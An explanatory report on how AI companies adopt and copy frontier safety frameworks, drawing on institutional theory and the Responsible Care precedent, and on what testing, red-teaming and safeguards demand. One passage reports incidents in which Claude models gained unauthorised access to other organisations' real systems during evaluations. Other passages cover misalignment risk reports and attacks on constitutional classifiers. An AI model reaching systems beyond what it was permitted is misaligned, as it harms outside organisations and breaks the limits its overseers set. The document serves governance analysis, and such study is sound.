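# How AI companies copy frontier safety frameworks, and whether they can carry them out

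## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they spread

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company says how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and by March 2025 nine more companies had published documents with largely the same parts. It is an open question whether a company that adopts another's safety policy can carry it out. The first three companies already had people who tested models for dangers, but several of the later ones had much less existing capacity for this work.

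Companies give these documents different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Elon Musk's xAI a Risk Management Framework. Most of them share the same basic idea.

### The if-then core

That idea is a conditional promise. Suppose a company tests whether a new model can coach someone with a basic science education through making a known biological weapon. The company has set a capability threshold in advance, the level of help at which ordinary protections are no longer enough. If the test result crosses that threshold, the company promises not to release the model until a named safeguard is working, such as a filter that blocks questions about weaponising pathogens.

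METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the idea, also used biological weapons as its first example. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It attached two requirements to the threshold. Users must be unable to get help with such weapons from the model, and the company's security must be good enough to prevent theft of the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any filter. A company that failed the first requirement could not let anyone use the model, even its own staff. A company that failed the second would have to protect the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security met the requirement.

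Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, apply the same logic in terms of risk management. They want companies to pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of control, so that when the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. The risk indicator might be a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the control indicator the share of hostile requests that a filter stops. The company should then be able to show, using a model of how harm would occur, that a filter of that quality keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit. Existing frameworks contain very little of this. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition.

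Even Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, can find it hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Anthropic (2026) reported that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial had unclear results. Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company without staff who can interpret such results would have little basis for making that decision.

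### The usual parts

METR listed the parts of a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), using the three originators' documents. In the March 2025 version, it checked whether the nine later frameworks had the same parts. It repeated the check in the December 2025 version, after several companies had revised their frameworks.

| Part | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
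|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on what users can get the model to do | 11 | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release for want of safeguards | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building the model | 7 | 8 |
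| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 10 | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 | 12 |

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a test. Good evaluators do this before they call a model safe, because a model may fail a test through bad prompting or missing tools rather than lack of ability. Elicitation is probably the part of a framework that depends most on skilled people, and in December 2025 it was also the rarest. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had no passage on it, while all twelve companies had written that they would update their policy, which is easy to promise. Demanding commitments are not always rare, though, since eleven of the twelve promise to secure their model weights,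 which is expensive. METR counted passages of text, so a tick in its table means only that the company wrote something on the subject.

The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all cover the automation of AI research and some form of weapons of mass destruction. Meta and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, cover only biological or chemical threats and cyberattacks. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are mostly not the catastrophic harms that concerned the companies that wrote the first frameworks.

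### From one policy to twelve

The first framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dates from 19 September 2023. METR published its own account of the concept a week later, but it had the idea first. In its announcement, Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach. The policy also places its commitments in the spirit of work by ARC Evals and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

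Governments quickly took an interest in these frameworks. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, ministers encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework that year, and Google DeepMind had a framework by the next summit, in Seoul.

The practice spread beyond its originators at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology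 Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, if it did not already have one.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the commitments, which is close to an outline for a frontier safety framework. The signatories agree to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe the safeguards that will keep risks below them. In extreme cases, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agree to be open about how they do all this. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for ignoring them.

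Four more companies, Nvidia, the coding company Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed by 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). By March, METR had listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025.

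Nearly all of that growth came around the Paris deadline. METR still counted twelve companies in December 2025, and Williams and Freund gave the same count in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI. Eight of the twenty signatories were missing from the list. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recorded that 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A public promise with a deadline seems to have led many companies to write something, but to have had little effect on the rest after the deadline passed.

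### How the text travels

Copying here means taking a framework's structure or wording from another company, a template or a legal text. The simplest form is one company copying another, and Anthropic wanted its policy to spread this way. In 2023 it hoped the document would give "useful inspiration" to other companies, and it still describes the kind of risk governance it wants as "exportable". It now counts the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its policy's successes. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but Williams and Freund also write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, though they don't name the companies. They worry that companies may copy retreats too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and other companies may take this as permission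 to weaken their own frameworks.

The adopters did not copy the strongest parts of their peers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where other industries offer clear models and companies can write commitments without new science.

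Frameworks also spread through METR. Its 2023 account came with sample language for each component of a policy and included guidance on much simpler policies for developers behind the frontier. Successive editions of *Common Elements* then put excerpts from the companies' documents side by side under common headings, so anyone drafting a framework can easily find wording to borrow. METR also offers to talk to companies that are considering a framework.

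METR has also written a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in which "we" refers to an imaginary developer. METR distributes it as an editable file in the public domain, so anyone may reuse the wording without permission or credit. It draws first on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and second on *Common Elements*. Some passages are nearly ready to use. For example, the section on cyberattacks sets its threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the imaginary company must have security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train and filter the model against harmful answers.

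METR warns that the safeguards in its draft may not be enough for the dangers they address. In *Published company policies*, its current index, METR describes its templates, including one for developers behind the frontier, as illustrative and not as recommendations. METR last updated the draft in August 2025, and an earlier version dates from April 2025. All twelve companies had published their frameworks by that April, so the draft could have shaped revisions and newcomers' frameworks, but not the first wave. The draft is also relevant to capacity, because its headings include qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources for evaluations and a healthy risk culture. A company can quickly copy text about these things whether or not it has them.

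The last route is law. Legislators in California and the drafters of the EU code built on the companies' voluntary frameworks, and companies now consult those legal texts when revising their frameworks. METR's December 2025 edition prints the relevant legal passages after the company excerpts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card by an advocacy group, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated fuller frameworks as the compliance deadlines approached. The group found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

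### Why similar wording proves little

Because there are so many routes, a resemblance between two frameworks is weak evidence that one company imitated the other. Both may have worked from METR's list or answered the Seoul commitments paragraph by paragraph. For instance, every signatory to the Seoul commitments promised not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, so finding that promise in two frameworks is almost no evidence of imitation.

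Even distinctive phrases can mislead about where a company got its wording. Magic lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among the dangers it watches for, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. ARC Evals used the same term in 2023, but Magic could have taken it from there or from the work of anyone who had since adopted it.

Microsoft's scale of low, medium, high and critical risk is a better candidate for direct borrowing. OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor, had used the same four grades in its first framework, and they appear neither in the Seoul text nor among METR's components. But security engineers have long rated software flaws with those four words, and Microsoft employs many security engineers, so it could have taken the scale from them. Showing imitation would take more evidence, such as an acknowledgement, a draft,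 or an odd phrase that no common source contains.

### Internal capacity

To carry out a safety framework, whether it wrote the framework or copied it, a company needs internal capacity, which consists of evaluation staff, security and governance. The evaluation staff have to bring out a model's real abilities, or the company will not know that the model has crossed a threshold. Security has to keep the model's weights from being stolen, or the other safeguards stop mattering. Governance requires someone with the authority to hold back a profitable release, and someone else to check whether they use it.

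The Seoul signatories promised to "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement" the commitments on risk, and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the task. Neither promise includes a number of people or a sum of money, so an outsider can hardly tell when a company has broken it.

Money helps with all of this, but a rich company can still lack internal capacity. When Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive in charge of risk, only Anthropic described such a post in any detail. G42, Microsoft and Cohere, a small company that came last in the overall ranking, mentioned something close to it. The other eight companies scored zero, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which are among the richest in the world. The scores measure documents, and a company may well have a risk officer it never mentions, but they give no sign that wealth automatically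 brings governance.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which AI companies did worst on protecting model weights. Money cannot yet buy some of that protection. The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security that would stop the most capable state hackers when they make a target their top priority. RAND's assessment, as quoted by Anthropic, is that reaching this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

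## Why organisations copy policies and when practice fails to follow

A company may have good reasons to publish a safety framework even if it lacks the staff and security to carry it out. Governments, customers and journalists can read the document, but few of them can inspect the work behind it. Sociologists described this gap between policy and practice in schools, hospitals and businesses decades before AI companies wrote frameworks. Development researchers later found a more damaging version in the governments of poor countries.

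### Adopting a structure to gain trust

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure means the departments, posts, programmes and written policies in an organisation chart or manual. Researchers kept finding organisations whose staff broke the rules and did not carry out decisions. Most theorists' explanation for formal structure, that organisations build it to coordinate complicated work, could therefore hardly be complete.

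Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many structures to gain legitimacy. The people around an organisation regard these structures as proper and support it for having them, whether or not they work. A firm without safety rules or a safety department looks negligent. A firm that hires economists can show investors a sophisticated forecast, even if nobody at the firm reads or believes it. If the plan fails, the managers can point out that they followed prudent procedures. Meyer and Rowan call the shared beliefs behind such structures "myths" because people accept them without checking whether the structure improves the work, though the beliefs may be true.

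Once a structure has this status, copying it takes little effort. Meyer and Rowan wrote that assembling the available parts into an organisation takes "only a little entrepreneurial energy", and METR's public-domain template for a safety framework is a ready-made part of this kind. They also noticed that powerful organisations try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone, as carmakers do when they try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car. Anthropic's wish for "exportable" risk governance fits this pattern, though a company that sincerely wanted a safer industry would wish for the same thing.

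A structure that exists to satisfy outsiders often fits the work badly, because general rules don't suit unusual cases and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that checked closely whether its work matched its structure would mostly record its own failures, so Meyer and Rowan expect it to avoid checking. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and play down data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of structure from work "decoupling". Accreditors, boards and government agencies help to sustain it, because they often find it easier to accept a credential at face value than to inspect the work.

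Decoupling should be most common where outsiders struggle to judge the output. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school taught its graduates nothing. AI companies produce both kinds of output. Customers soon learn whether a model writes good code, but almost nobody outside the company can tell whether its safeguards would stop a determined terrorist. A company could therefore manage its product work closely and its safety work loosely without anyone deciding to.

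Meyer and Rowan present no new data. They argue from examples and earlier research and end by proposing tests, so their article is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence for them.

### Why organisations become alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They called this process institutional isomorphism, described three forms of it, and offered twelve hypotheses about where to expect the most similarity.

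Coercive isomorphism is DiMaggio and Powell's term for organisations becoming alike under pressure from political influence and the need for legitimacy. They link this pressure to dependence, so an organisation that relies on a few powerful suppliers of resources should face more of it. The voluntary Seoul commitments are a mild form of this pressure, and a law that requires a safety framework is a much stronger one.

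In mimetic isomorphism, organisations respond to uncertainty by copying others. They do this when their goals are ambiguous or they don't understand their technology well, and both conditions hold in frontier AI safety. There is no agreed way to decide how much risk of biological misuse is tolerable, so a company without its own research on the question might sensibly start from Anthropic's answer.

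Normative isomorphism comes from professions. People with the same training and contacts have similar ideas of good practice, and they bring them to the organisations that employ them. DiMaggio and Powell also connect this form with how far a field has developed settled roles and regular contact between its members. Two evaluators who learned from the same METR reports could write very similar frameworks at rival companies. The three forms are hard to separate in practice because all of them may affect a company at once.

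DiMaggio and Powell add that isomorphism makes an organisation's dealings with others easier but does not necessarily make it more efficient internally. Nor does it necessarily make it less efficient. Companies that look alike may also work alike, or they may have little in common beyond their paperwork. Sociologists seem not to have settled when each of these happens. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the field, found surprisingly few studies of how isomorphism relates to decoupling, the separation of formal policy from practice.

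### Two kinds of decoupling

A policy can fail to achieve its purpose even if a company carries it out fully. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) call this means-ends decoupling. They argue that researchers had overlooked it and concentrated on policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out.

Suppose a company promises to test whether each major model can help someone make biological weapons. If it releases a model without running the tests, that is policy-practice decoupling. If it runs every test on schedule, but the questions measure only textbook knowledge and reveal little about whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, that is means-ends decoupling. An auditor with a checklist can find the first problem, but finding the second takes someone who understands the danger, and a company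 short of evaluators may not employ such a person.

Bromley and Powell consider means-ends decoupling the more common and more consequential problem today. Outsiders increasingly press organisations to do what their policies say, and it is usually easier to show that an activity took place than that it worked. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals. A safety team, for example, might spend much of its year documenting compliance. Frequent revisions to a framework could be a symptom of means-ends decoupling, but they could also mean that the company is learning from experience.

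Certified standards face a similar problem. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) responded to an article by Wijen that applied both kinds of decoupling to the trade-off between compliance and achievement in sustainability standards. A rule that every certified farm must plant a strip of trees is easy to check, but it may do little for wildlife on many of the farms. A capability threshold defined as a score on one fixed test has the same weakness. Anyone can verify the score, but it may stop being informative as models and misuse change.

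### Isomorphic mimicry and premature load bearing

The organisations in Meyer and Rowan's account mostly survive and even do useful work. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) studied governments that do worse, reforming for decades and still failing at basic tasks. One cause they identify is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation adopts the outward forms of successful organisations elsewhere to hide that it does not function. GSDRC's *Fragile states stuck in a capability trap*, a summary of an earlier paper on the idea, illustrates it with a police force. A government can create ranks, uniforms, buildings and an organisation chart much more easily than a force that enforces the law.

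Pritchett and colleagues partly blame imitation on the people who fund and judge organisations. An organisation can earn legitimacy by achieving something or by pointing to a model that worked elsewhere, and if these people reward the second, imitation becomes the sensible strategy. Aid donors often do reward it, because counting training sessions and reforms is easier than showing that a service improved. Anyone who ranks AI companies by the text of their frameworks risks creating the same incentive.

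Education in India is one of their cases. In 1996 a research team found that 48% of teachers were absent in rural areas of the states it surveyed. The national government started a large programme to improve primary schools in 2001. When researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was up and many buildings were better, but their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%. Mozambique's reform of its public finances went somewhat better. On a donor-designed scale, its laws and formal systems averaged a B and their implementation averaged a C. Officials complained that they lacked the management skills the new systems needed.

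The second cause that Pritchett and colleagues describe is premature load bearing, in which an organisation takes on tasks that are too demanding, too soon. Shah (2016), writing about public administration in India, explains the metaphor with a bridge that collapses under a truck heavier than it can carry. The phrase comes from medicine, where patients must keep weight off certain injuries. *Building State Capability*, a 2017 book by the same three researchers, applies the term to governments that adopt mechanisms they lack the capacity to make work.

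Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, argues that copying best practice from more capable administrations made it harder for weaker ones to build capability, because unrealistic expectations get in the way of local learning and weaken support for change. Something similar could happen at an AI company with two safety staff and a framework that requires regular testing for four kinds of danger. The two would probably run a quick public benchmark for each danger and record a pass. If the framework had covered only one danger, they might have learned to test for it properly.

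A weak organisation should often adopt a smaller policy, but Pritchett and colleagues observe that reformers prefer whatever is state of the art. AI companies have a similar problem. METR offers a lighter template for developers behind the frontier, but a company that follows a modest framework may still rank below one that publishes an ambitious framework and ignores it.

Copying isn't always bad. Pritchett and colleagues think everyone should adopt a universal technical solution, such as an effective vaccine, as fast as possible. They worry about copying in work that needs many discretionary decisions. By that standard, a small AI company can safely copy a rule about encrypting model weights, but it can't copy the judgement an evaluator needs to interpret an unexpected test result.

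The analogy with governments is also limited because AI companies face competitors and a country's police force doesn't. Competition might drive out companies that only look capable, but customers mostly reward good products, and a company can build those without being good at safety evaluations.

### Evidence from Responsible Care and other corporate policies

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a close precedent for frontier safety frameworks. The industry's trade association launched it in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted the result,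 signed by its chief executive. The programme did not require outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

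Total pounds of emissions would have been a poor measure, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report when a company spills it. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, separately for each sector and year. Its relative emissions were

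RE = E − E\*

where E is the facility's weighted emissions and E\* is the amount predicted for its size and sector. They standardised this difference, so a positive score meant a facility was dirtier than its peers. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by their share of its production.

Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that were dirtier than others in their sector were also more likely to be members. But King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster, even in a model that adjusted for stable differences between firms.

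If a programme has no penalties, poor performers can join it to hide among better ones, and members can let their efforts slip because nobody is checking. King and Lenox compare such a programme to a smoke screen and to insurance, since a member can say after an accident that it was following accepted practice.

Still, this null result does not prove that the programme was useless. Besides emissions, it covered emergency planning and workers' health. Members may also have taught suppliers better methods or raised expectations across the industry. Non-members would then have improved too, and the comparison would have missed that effect.

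The study also cannot separate the two kinds of decoupling. Some members may have ignored the codes, while others may have followed them faithfully and achieved little, because the codes specified activities rather than results. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices.

Other companies have adopted financial policies symbolically. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American companies were under pressure to show that they kept their managers under control, and announcing a share buyback programme was one accepted way to do so. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed such programmes over six years and found that some companies carried them out while others adopted them largely for show. Share purchases appear in a company's accounts, so symbolic adoption seems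 possible without complete secrecy, perhaps as long as few people check.

A company can fail to follow its own policy without intending to deceive anyone. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, interviewed 359 people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a company responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could arise without anyone intending it. An AI company that misses its own testing deadline might be misleading the public, or its policy staff might have promised something that its engineers never agreed to.

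### How a symbolic policy can become real

A company that adopts a policy for appearances may not be able to keep it purely symbolic. It may hire a manager to run the programme, and the manager may want it to work. Employees may take the policy seriously, and critics can quote it. Meyer and Rowan allowed for some of this. They thought people who publicly commit to a structure also try behind the scenes to make things work, and they described this good faith as "in no way fraudulent".

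Responsible Care did become stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme answered King and Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal government report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

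Critics did push a voluntary policy towards more substance here, but the evidence is thin. King was describing the influence of King's own work, and neither account measures whether members cut pollution faster after the changes. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

King and Lenox also had unusually good data for challenging the industry, because the government already required both members and non-members to report their emissions. AI companies publish system cards, but a comparable study of these companies would need test results as uniform as those emissions reports.

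King concludes that effective voluntary programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks (often by third parties), and forums where members can revise the rules. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had much stronger means of enforcement than Responsible Care. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its own assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

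A company's existing capacity also seems to matter. King and Lenox cite Nash and Howard's study of 16 facilities, which found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. The sample is small, but the result is plausible, because competent people already in place can use a new policy to ask for more money and authority, and a company without them has nobody to ask.

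All this assumes that the people applying the pressure want results. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) argues that policymakers often promote practices as rituals and expect organisations to understand this without being told. The Seoul commitments could be an example, since several signatories missed the deadline without penalty. But the same thing would have happened if governments had cared a great deal but had no power to enforce the promise.

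### Four expectations for AI companies

The theories and cases lead to four expectations that one can check against the record of AI companies.

| Expectation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Late adopters write vaguer frameworks | Fewer numbers, named posts and testing dates than in the originators' documents | Later frameworks that are as specific as the early ones |
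| Practice lags most where work is costly and hard to observe | Documents that appear on time, with weak elicitation or weight security behind them | Gaps of similar size for cheap, visible promises |
| Law makes the text more similar | Companies under the same law move towards the same headings and wording after it passes | Companies outside the law converge just as much |
| Adopting a policy sometimes builds capacity | New evaluators, security staff or outside testers who do work that the framework names | The same staff and tests years later |

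An originator can describe work it already does, whereas a late adopter mainly has to meet an expectation that others have created, and general language may be enough for that. Because a late adopter can also copy precise thresholds from earlier policies, its vagueness should be most visible in the parts it cannot copy, such as who decides on a release and who runs the tests. Responsible Care gives this prediction little support, because King and Lenox found that firms that joined after 1990 were much like the existing members. Timing also distinguishes poorly between AI companies, since so many published around the same summit. But the late adopters include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so a comparison can partly separate the effect of lateness from that of lack of money.

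Practice seems most likely to fall short in elicitation, because outsiders who see a low score cannot tell how hard the testers tried. Weight security is similar, since outsiders may learn of a weakness only after a theft, if at all. Honest companies also keep the details of their defences secret, so silence is weak evidence of bad security. A fair test needs evidence from incidents, audits or staff accounts.

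Coercive isomorphism predicts that laws requiring frameworks will make them more alike. But the frameworks already resembled each other before any law required them, so it is more useful to compare versions of the same company's framework from before and after the law. Even a clear increase in similarity would be evidence only about the text. A legal duty to follow a framework might also bring practice closer to policy, but companies could still carry out tests that miss the danger.

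The last expectation is hard to refute without conditions, because it includes the word "sometimes". Nash and Howard's result suggests that growth is more likely at a company that already has a few evaluators, and King's conclusions suggest that outside checks help. If Pritchett and colleagues are right, a company that starts with no evaluators and a long list of promises should make little progress, or even learn bad habits. Hiring alone would not confirm the expectation, because AI companies grow quickly and hire for many reasons. The new staff would need to be doing something the company had promised in its framework and previously could not do.

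## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: what carrying out a framework takes

An adopter can easily read what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise in their frameworks, but it is much harder to tell how much work those promises create. None of the three seems to have published a full budget or headcount for that work, though they have disclosed parts of it. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 gives a rough idea of the order in which the work happens. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic and outside researchers have published more than OpenAI about some of the steps.

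### Deciding what to test

The work starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. Whoever writes it has to decide who the attacker is, what currently stops that person, and which of the model's abilities would remove the obstacle. At OpenAI's Critical level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. To show that a model can do this, testers need realistic, well-defended targets and proof that the flaws are new, which a general hacking exam would not provide. They also have to avoid giving the model hints.

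The written argument can be very long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. An earlier, smaller report gives some idea of the staff involved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers, and METR reviewed the argument from outside. That count leaves out everyone who ran the underlying tests.

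### Finding out what the model can do

Next, evaluators test the model and have to elicit its best performance. They give it tools, time and repeated attempts, and often switch off its safeguards, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with the company's released models.

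This makes the tests themselves risky. The same assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. So a company needs people who can secure a test environment as well as people who can write the tests, and it still has to check the work of any contractor it hires.

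Companies also have to repeat the tests. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, and after every three months of further training. OpenAI reported preliminary evidence on 18 August that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed this on 1 September after additional evaluations. The testing as a whole must have taken longer than the two weeks between these announcements.

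Expert red-teamers look for dangers that a fixed test misses. They are specialists in fields such as virology or computer security who try to get dangerous help from the model in any way they can think of. OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts for this in 2023, according to its GPT-4 system card, but did not publish what they cost. One of the few public prices for this kind of work is the salary of $555,000 a year plus equity that OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025.

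Even with all this, skilled evaluators can disagree about a result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Part of the difficulty is that the models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the scores provide little information, as a cybersecurity blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out.

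### What a human trial involves

The direct way to measure how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work is to run a trial in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports one, and is probably the most useful public guide to the size of such a trial.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure after seeing the results.

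Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the other group. That difference also narrowly missed statistical significance.

About nine of the trial's 153 participants completed the core tasks, which is too few to detect a moderate benefit from AI. A company could therefore run a summer-long trial of this size, in a real laboratory with staff to supervise it, and still not know whether its model had crossed a threshold. The paper came out about six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already available. No company could run a trial like this for every release. Most will have to run smaller studies, or pay for a large trial occasionally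 and use its results to estimate the effect of newer models.

The reassuring result may already be out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. He gave these results as a reason for Anthropic's strong biological safeguards.

### Testing the safeguards

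If a model is dangerous, the company has to show that its protections work. When OpenAI announced its current framework, it described a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how the company verified them.

Anthropic has published some figures for this step in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes smaller models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying. None found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. A later, more practical version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A large company can perhaps absorb that, but a small one with thin margins would have a strong reason to weaken the filter or leave it out.

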